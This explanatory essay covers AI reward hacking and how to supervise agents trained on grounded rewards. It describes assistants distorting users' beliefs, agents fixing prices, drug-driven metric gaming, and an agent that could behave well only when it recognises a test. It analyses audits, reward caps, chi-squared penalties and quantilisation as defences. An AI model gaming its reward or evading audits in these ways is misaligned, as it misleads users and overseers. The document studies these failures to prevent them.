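*Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 paper by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used a language model to search about 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which concerned beliefs about reality, occurred in roughly one in 1,300 conversations.

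Users gave a thumbs-up to the worrying conversations more often than to ordinary ones. Ratings fell below normal when there were signs that a user had acted on a distorted value judgement, or had sent a message Claude wrote and then regretted it. But users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them still gave good ratings. The findings are correlations, and the researchers couldn't follow anyone after the conversation ended. They still fit the pattern that Carroll and colleagues describe, since feedback reflected the harm when users came to regret what they had done, but not when the conversation had also changed what they believed.

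### Which errors feedback can correct

Feedback is most likely to correct an error that the user notices quickly and that someone can still undo. The errors of the proposed rewards differ widely on these points:

| Error | Does the user notice? | How soon? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late walks cut into sleep | Yes | Within days | Yes |
| A Spanish tutor neglects conversation | Yes, on a first trip to Spain | After months or years | Yes, with more lessons |
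| A drug lowers heart rate without improving health | Probably not | Perhaps never | Not if it has done lasting harm |
| A vending agent fixes prices | The owner sees higher profits | Perhaps never | Only partly, with refunds |
| An assistant changes what its user wants | Probably not | Perhaps never | Only with difficulty |

The vending machine's error is obvious to the customers who overpay, but the agent's user is the owner, who has every reason to be satisfied. Silver and Sutton's scheme adjusts the reward based on the user's feedback, so harm to anyone else affects the reward only if the user minds. The same problem arises when a chemical company's agent earns carbon credits by making waste gas.

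Harm that users notice late is easier to correct than harm they never notice. A company can ask users about advice they took six months ago, and the shopping experiment suggests that this would help. But by then the agent may have given the same advice to many other people, and the company needs records that link each complaint to the advice that led to it.

OpenAI could restore the old version of GPT-4o in about a day because it had kept a copy, but it could not withdraw the advice the new version had already given.

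## Choosing and supervising a grounded reward

Users can correct only the errors they notice, so an agent's designers have to find the rest. Managers have the same problem with staff, and researchers have tested some of their safeguards in randomised trials. The evidence for others is thinner:

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Evidence from people | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several metrics | Tricks that raise only one number | Laboratory experiments | Someone has to choose the weights |
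| A cap on the reward | Extremes, such as eleven hours in bed | Part of a successful sleep trial, but not tested separately | No reward for doing better than the cap |
| Audit measures outside the reward | False indicators and neglect | Exposed score inflation in schools | Slow and expensive |
| Random audits | Tampering | Randomised trials | Need penalties as well as inspectors |
| Sensors out of reach | Tampering | A randomised trial, combined with pay | No protection against gaming |
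| Human judgement | Unmeasured goods | Widely recommended, with mixed results | Bias and favouritism |

### Several metrics and a cap

In "Lost in Translation" (2012), Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that people paid a bonus for one measure of a company's strategy tended to treat the measure as if it were the strategy, and that paying them for several measures weakened this tendency. An agent that learns only from reward has no idea of the strategy apart from that reward, so adding metrics helps only when a trick that raises one doesn't raise the others.

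*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) applied this idea to the models that imitate human raters, using several so that the others could offset one model's mistake. This works best when the models make different mistakes. A watch, a phone and a chest strap would all record a slow pulse in a user on ivabradine. A more useful addition would be a measure the drug doesn't improve, such as how far the user can run in twelve minutes.

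A cap on each metric stops the agent from pushing it to extremes and limits trade-offs between metrics. Once the user has reached the cap on steps, for example, extra walking can't make up for lost sleep. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a way to choose the caps, based on work by Moskovitz and colleagues. Researchers train several agents on the reward without a cap and score them on a separate, more trusted measure. They note the reward at which the trusted measure peaks for each agent, take the lowest such value, and train the final agent only up to that point. This is reasonable for chatbots in a laboratory, but a health company can't test uncapped assistants on users to find out where the harm begins, so it would have to take its caps from medical research.

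People sometimes respond to caps by saving the excess for later. In "The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions" (1985), Paul Healy found that managers whose bonuses had reached the maximum tended to choose accounting methods that moved profits into later years. An assistant can't save Monday's steps for Tuesday, but it still has a reason to secure tomorrow's capped reward, for example by controlling the watch.

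### Checks outside the reward

An *audit measure*, which is kept out of the reward, can reveal when a rising reward doesn't reflect better work. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports that one revision of a language model's instructions raised the share of its explanations that an AI judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had picked up vocabulary that the judge tended to accept, but its precision in identifying defects, the audit measure, hadn't changed. A supervisor who waited for precision to fall would have missed the problem, so a rising reward with a flat audit measure should count as a warning.

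Designers also have to avoid making the audit a target themselves, which happens if they test many changes and release whichever version passes. If a company tries ten useless changes to its assistant, and each has a 5% chance of passing the audit by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

The best evidence that audits change behaviour comes from studies of governments. In "Monitoring Corruption" (2007), Benjamin Olken studied road building in over 600 Indonesian villages. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate their actual cost. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced the share of spending that was missing by eight percentage points. Officials also gave more of the jobs to relatives, so they seem to have partly replaced one form of corruption with another.

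It also matters who chooses the auditor. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire and pay the firms that checked their pollution. In "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut pollution. The trial tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much the random rechecks contributed.

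Keeping the reward formula unpredictable has less support. In "Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision" (2018), Ederer, Holden and Meyer show in a theoretical model that workers balance their efforts better when they don't know how much each task will count. But this works because workers dislike risk, whereas a standard reinforcement learning agent maximises average reward. If a coin toss each night decides whether sleep or steps will count, the agent has the same incentives as if each always counted for half. Random inspections can still deter gaming if training penalises any gaming they find.

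For sensors, the best trial I know of would be hard to repeat with software, because it relied on schoolchildren.

In "Incentives Work" (2012), Duflo, Hanna and Ryan gave cameras with tamper-proof clocks to teachers in rural Indian schools. A pupil photographed the teacher at the start and end of each day, and the teacher's pay depended on the photographs. Absence fell by 21 percentage points, and pupils' test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations. The cameras and the pay scheme were introduced together, but the pay would have had little effect without a record that teachers couldn't alter. A clinic's own equipment could provide such a record for a fitness assistant, although it wouldn't show that a pill had slowed someone's pulse.

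Human judgement can account for things nobody measured, but it has its own problems. In "Subjectivity and the Weighting of Performance Measures" (2003), Ittner, Larcker and Meyer studied a financial company that let supervisors decide how much each measure counted towards bonuses. The supervisors relied mostly on financial results, ignored some measures that predicted future performance, and changed their criteria from quarter to quarter. After complaints of favouritism, the company went back to paying commission on revenue. MONA gives human judgement a larger role by training the agent on an overseer's approval of each step.

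### Penalising unfamiliar situations

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that a bounded reward must be combined with a limit on how far the agent's behaviour can drift. Two methods set such a limit by comparing the agent with a *trusted policy*, meaning behaviour that people already accept, such as the advice of qualified trainers.

The first comes from *Correlated Proxies*, by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan. They note that designers choose a proxy with ordinary behaviour in mind. When people drive normally, for instance, higher average speeds go with shorter journey times. They therefore require a proxy to correlate positively with the true reward, with correlation r, across the situations and actions that occur under the trusted policy. This requirement excludes proxies that were poor from the start. Reward hacking then means doing worse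 than the trusted policy on the true reward.

A proxy can correlate positively with true quality and still be unsafe to optimise. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers, whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A model normally produces each of the first two 49% of the time and the third 2%. The reward correctly ranks the first above the second, so it looks informative in ordinary use. But it scores the third above both, so optimisation makes the worst answer more common.

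Developers of chatbots usually penalise unfamiliar actions, but a series of ordinary actions can add up to a very unusual result. An assistant that suggests going to bed two minutes later each night never sends a strange message, but after ninety days it has moved bedtime by three hours. In a diabetes simulation, an agent whose proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin gave only slightly smaller doses than the trusted policy, but the patients' glucose still drifted far outside the healthy range.

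*Correlated Proxies* therefore penalises changes in the *occupancy measure*, which is how much of its time a policy spends in each situation, or taking each action in each situation, with later time discounted. It compares two policies using the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = average of (agent's share of time ÷ trusted policy's share of time) − 1

The average is over the situations and actions that the agent encounters. If the agent spends all its time in situations that make up a fifth of the trusted policy's time, and divides its time among them in the same proportions as the trusted policy does, each ratio is 5 and χ² is 4. If those situations make up a tenth of the trusted policy's time, χ² is 9.

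The χ² divergence penalises behaviour that is rare under the trusted policy much more than the usual KL divergence does. Suppose an agent spends 1% of its time in a situation that the trusted policy encounters once in a million steps. The KL divergence is about 0.08, but the χ² divergence is about 100.

The agent then maximises

proxy return − λ√χ², where λ = σ√(1 − r²)

and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the trusted policy. A weaker correlation means a larger penalty. The method rests on a theorem, in which both gains are relative to the trusted policy and in standard deviations:

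gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)] ÷ r

For example, if r is 0.8 and the proxy has gained 1.5, a χ² of 4 means the true reward has gained at least (1.5 − 1.2) ÷ 0.8, or about 0.4. If χ² is 9, the lower bound is about −0.4, so the true reward may have fallen. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find a policy with a positive lower bound. Calculating r also requires measuring the true reward on a sample of trusted behaviour, which is another use for an audit measure.

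The researchers couldn't calculate χ² directly in complicated environments, so they trained a second network to distinguish the agent's situations from the trusted policy's and used its output to estimate the penalty. The table gives the true reward in four simulations. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato watering |
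|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The new penalty prevented hacking in all four cases. It achieved about 86% of the improvement gained by training on the true reward for glucose, but only about 11% for the pandemic. These results are for the best penalty strength the researchers tried, which they chose using the true reward. A real designer couldn't do that, though the method worked over a fairly wide range of strengths.

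Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that this method gives only weak protection against the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. They trained agents against that worst case instead and got better worst-case results in five environments. They also show that the correlation does not constrain the true reward in situations the trusted policy never encounters, so the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad however strong the penalty is.

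### Choosing at random from the best tenth

*Quantilisation*, which the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, limits the agent without a penalty. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. A fitness assistant could use it like this:

1. Collect 1,000 training plans from the trusted policy.
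2. Rank them by the reward they should earn.
3. Keep the best 10%.
4. Pick one of those at random.

With a fraction q in place of 10%, no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. For any harm that the reward leaves out, it follows that

expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ expected cost of the trusted policy ÷ q.

Suppose one of a thousand plans causes a serious injury, which counts as 100 units of harm. Picking a plan at random gives an expected harm of 0.1. If the dangerous plan has the highest score, a maximiser always picks it, and the harm is 100. Picking at random from the top-scoring 10% of plans limits the expected harm to 1, and picking from the top 1% limits it to 10.

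Being more selective can therefore lower the guaranteed average result. If the plans' scores follow a standard normal distribution, the highest-scoring fifth average 1.4, and subtracting the largest possible expected harm of 0.5 leaves 0.9. The same calculation gives about 0.76 for the top tenth and −7.3 for the top hundredth.

Quantilisation also helps with the glitchy watch, which occasionally adds a huge number to a plan's score. With 10,000 plans, the average true value of the chosen plan is as follows:

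| | Noisy watch | Glitchy watch |
|---|---|---|
| Plan with the highest score | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| Random plan from the best 10% | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The random choice gives up more than half of the benefit if the errors are mild, but avoids losing all of it if they are extreme. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a similar result for an agent that receives false readings in some situations. If 1% of situations give false readings, the agent should choose at random among the situations with a reading of at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

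Experiments have been less encouraging. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilisers that learned from human demonstrations of three simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing pinball. The quantilisers beat ordinary optimisers, which gamed the proxy in all three tasks. But a quantiliser clearly beat simple imitation of all the demonstrations only in the hopping task, and quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. A related method for robots chooses randomly among 75 candidate actions, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be chosen. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that this helped only modestly, because no single setting worked best for every kind of scoring error.

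The guarantee also weakens when an agent makes many choices in a row. If it picks from the best 10% every day, a particular sequence of two actions can become 100 times as likely, and a sequence of thirty can become 10³⁰ times as likely. Choosing among complete three-month plans avoids this, but someone has to supply the plans.

### What the trusted policy has to be like

Both methods assume that the trusted policy's mistakes are tolerable, even if the agent makes them more often than the trusted policy does. Suppose the trusted policy comes from doctors' records, and 1% of the plans include a drug that slows the heart. Those plans would score well on resting heart rate. If they all ranked in the top 10%, the quantiliser would recommend the drug to one user in ten. Designers could remove such plans first, but only if they knew the drug was a problem.

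The trusted policy must also include some actions that are better than its average, or departing from it gains nothing. *when to use quantilization* explains that imitation is the better choice when the proxy barely distinguishes between actions. Quantilisation gives the best guarantee when the proxy may overestimate an action's value by any amount but can't greatly underestimate it. If the proxy misses enormous benefits from some rare actions, the agent could lose those benefits by favouring other actions.

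The trusted policy will often be a model that predicts what trusted people would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a KL penalty then becomes unreliable for an advanced agent. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor can't be sure what a person would do, so it gives some probability to strange actions, and the agent can take one of them with little penalty. The systems of 2024 were too weak to show this failure exactly as the theory describes, but an experiment with a language model suggested that it could matter in practice.

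Even with an accurate trusted policy, both methods discourage the unfamiliar strategies that Silver and Sutton hope agents will find.

### Where agents differ from employees

The trials with teachers and officials tested safeguards on people who changed their behaviour slowly. An assistant that retrains every five hours, as Composer does, would be updated 432 times between two quarterly audits. An audit schedule that suits a school could leave the assistant unsupervised for most of its development.

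All copies of an assistant can also learn the same trick at once, which a bank's staff would not. But this makes the assistant easier to audit, because what inspectors learn about some copies applies to the rest. If the assistant harms one user in 1,000, a check of 3,000 randomly chosen users has a 95% chance of including at least one who was harmed.

Many of the safeguards also depend on professional norms, so an incentive that did not harm unrewarded learning in India might harm it when used with an agent trained only on reward. An audit can deter an official who has merely heard about it, but it affects an agent only if the consequences enter the agent's training or the agent can reason about them.

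In other ways, software is much easier to supervise than a bank's branch managers. Developers can save every message, run the same version through thousands of test cases and restore an old copy within hours. But an agent that recognises a test could behave well only during the test, as Volkswagen's cars did.

### A reward for the fitness assistant

The original fitness formula had no limits, so ivabradine could earn ten extra points a day. A capped version might be

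daily points = hours asleep (up to 7) + thousands of steps (up to 8) + fall in resting heart rate (up to 5).

The maximum score is 20 points. A user who sleeps seven hours, walks 9,000 steps and has lowered their heart rate by four beats earns 7 + 8 + 4 = 19. Ivabradine would now add only one point for this user, though it could still add five for someone whose heart rate hadn't fallen. The starting heart rate comes from the two weeks before the assistant is switched on, so the assistant can't inflate it by getting the user to drink coffee.

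For the audit, the company recruits 2,000 volunteers and randomly assigns half to the assistant. The rest get the same watch and a leaflet about exercise. Every three months, gym staff measure how far each person can run or walk in twelve minutes. The company also asks about medicines, injuries and daytime sleepiness, and keeps all the results out of training.

Suppose individual changes in distance have a standard deviation of 150 metres. The difference between the two groups' averages then has a standard error of about 7 metres. The company could use this rule:

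**Stop training and restore the previous version if the assistant's group is at least 1 point a day ahead on the reward but less than 13 metres ahead on distance.**

If an assistant earned the extra points without improving fitness, the rule would fail to stop it only about 3% of the time at each test. But about 15% of the time, the rule would also stop an assistant that really added 20 metres, so the company should investigate before abandoning an assistant that has been stopped.

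Suppose the assistant learns to encourage users to ask their doctors for ivabradine, and 30% of its group start taking it. If each gains five points, the group's average rises by 1.5 points. The distance the group can run barely changes, so the rule stops training at the next test. The question about medicines helps the company find the cause, and the company can then remove heart rate from the reward. By then, some users may have been taking an unnecessary drug for nearly three months.

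The same rule would miss an assistant that persuades users to give up evenings with friends for long walks and early nights. The users sleep more, take more steps and run 40 metres further than the comparison group. Their answers about medicines, injuries and sleepiness are reassuring, and the company sees two rising numbers. Someone reading a sample of the messages might notice how often the assistant advised people to stay in.
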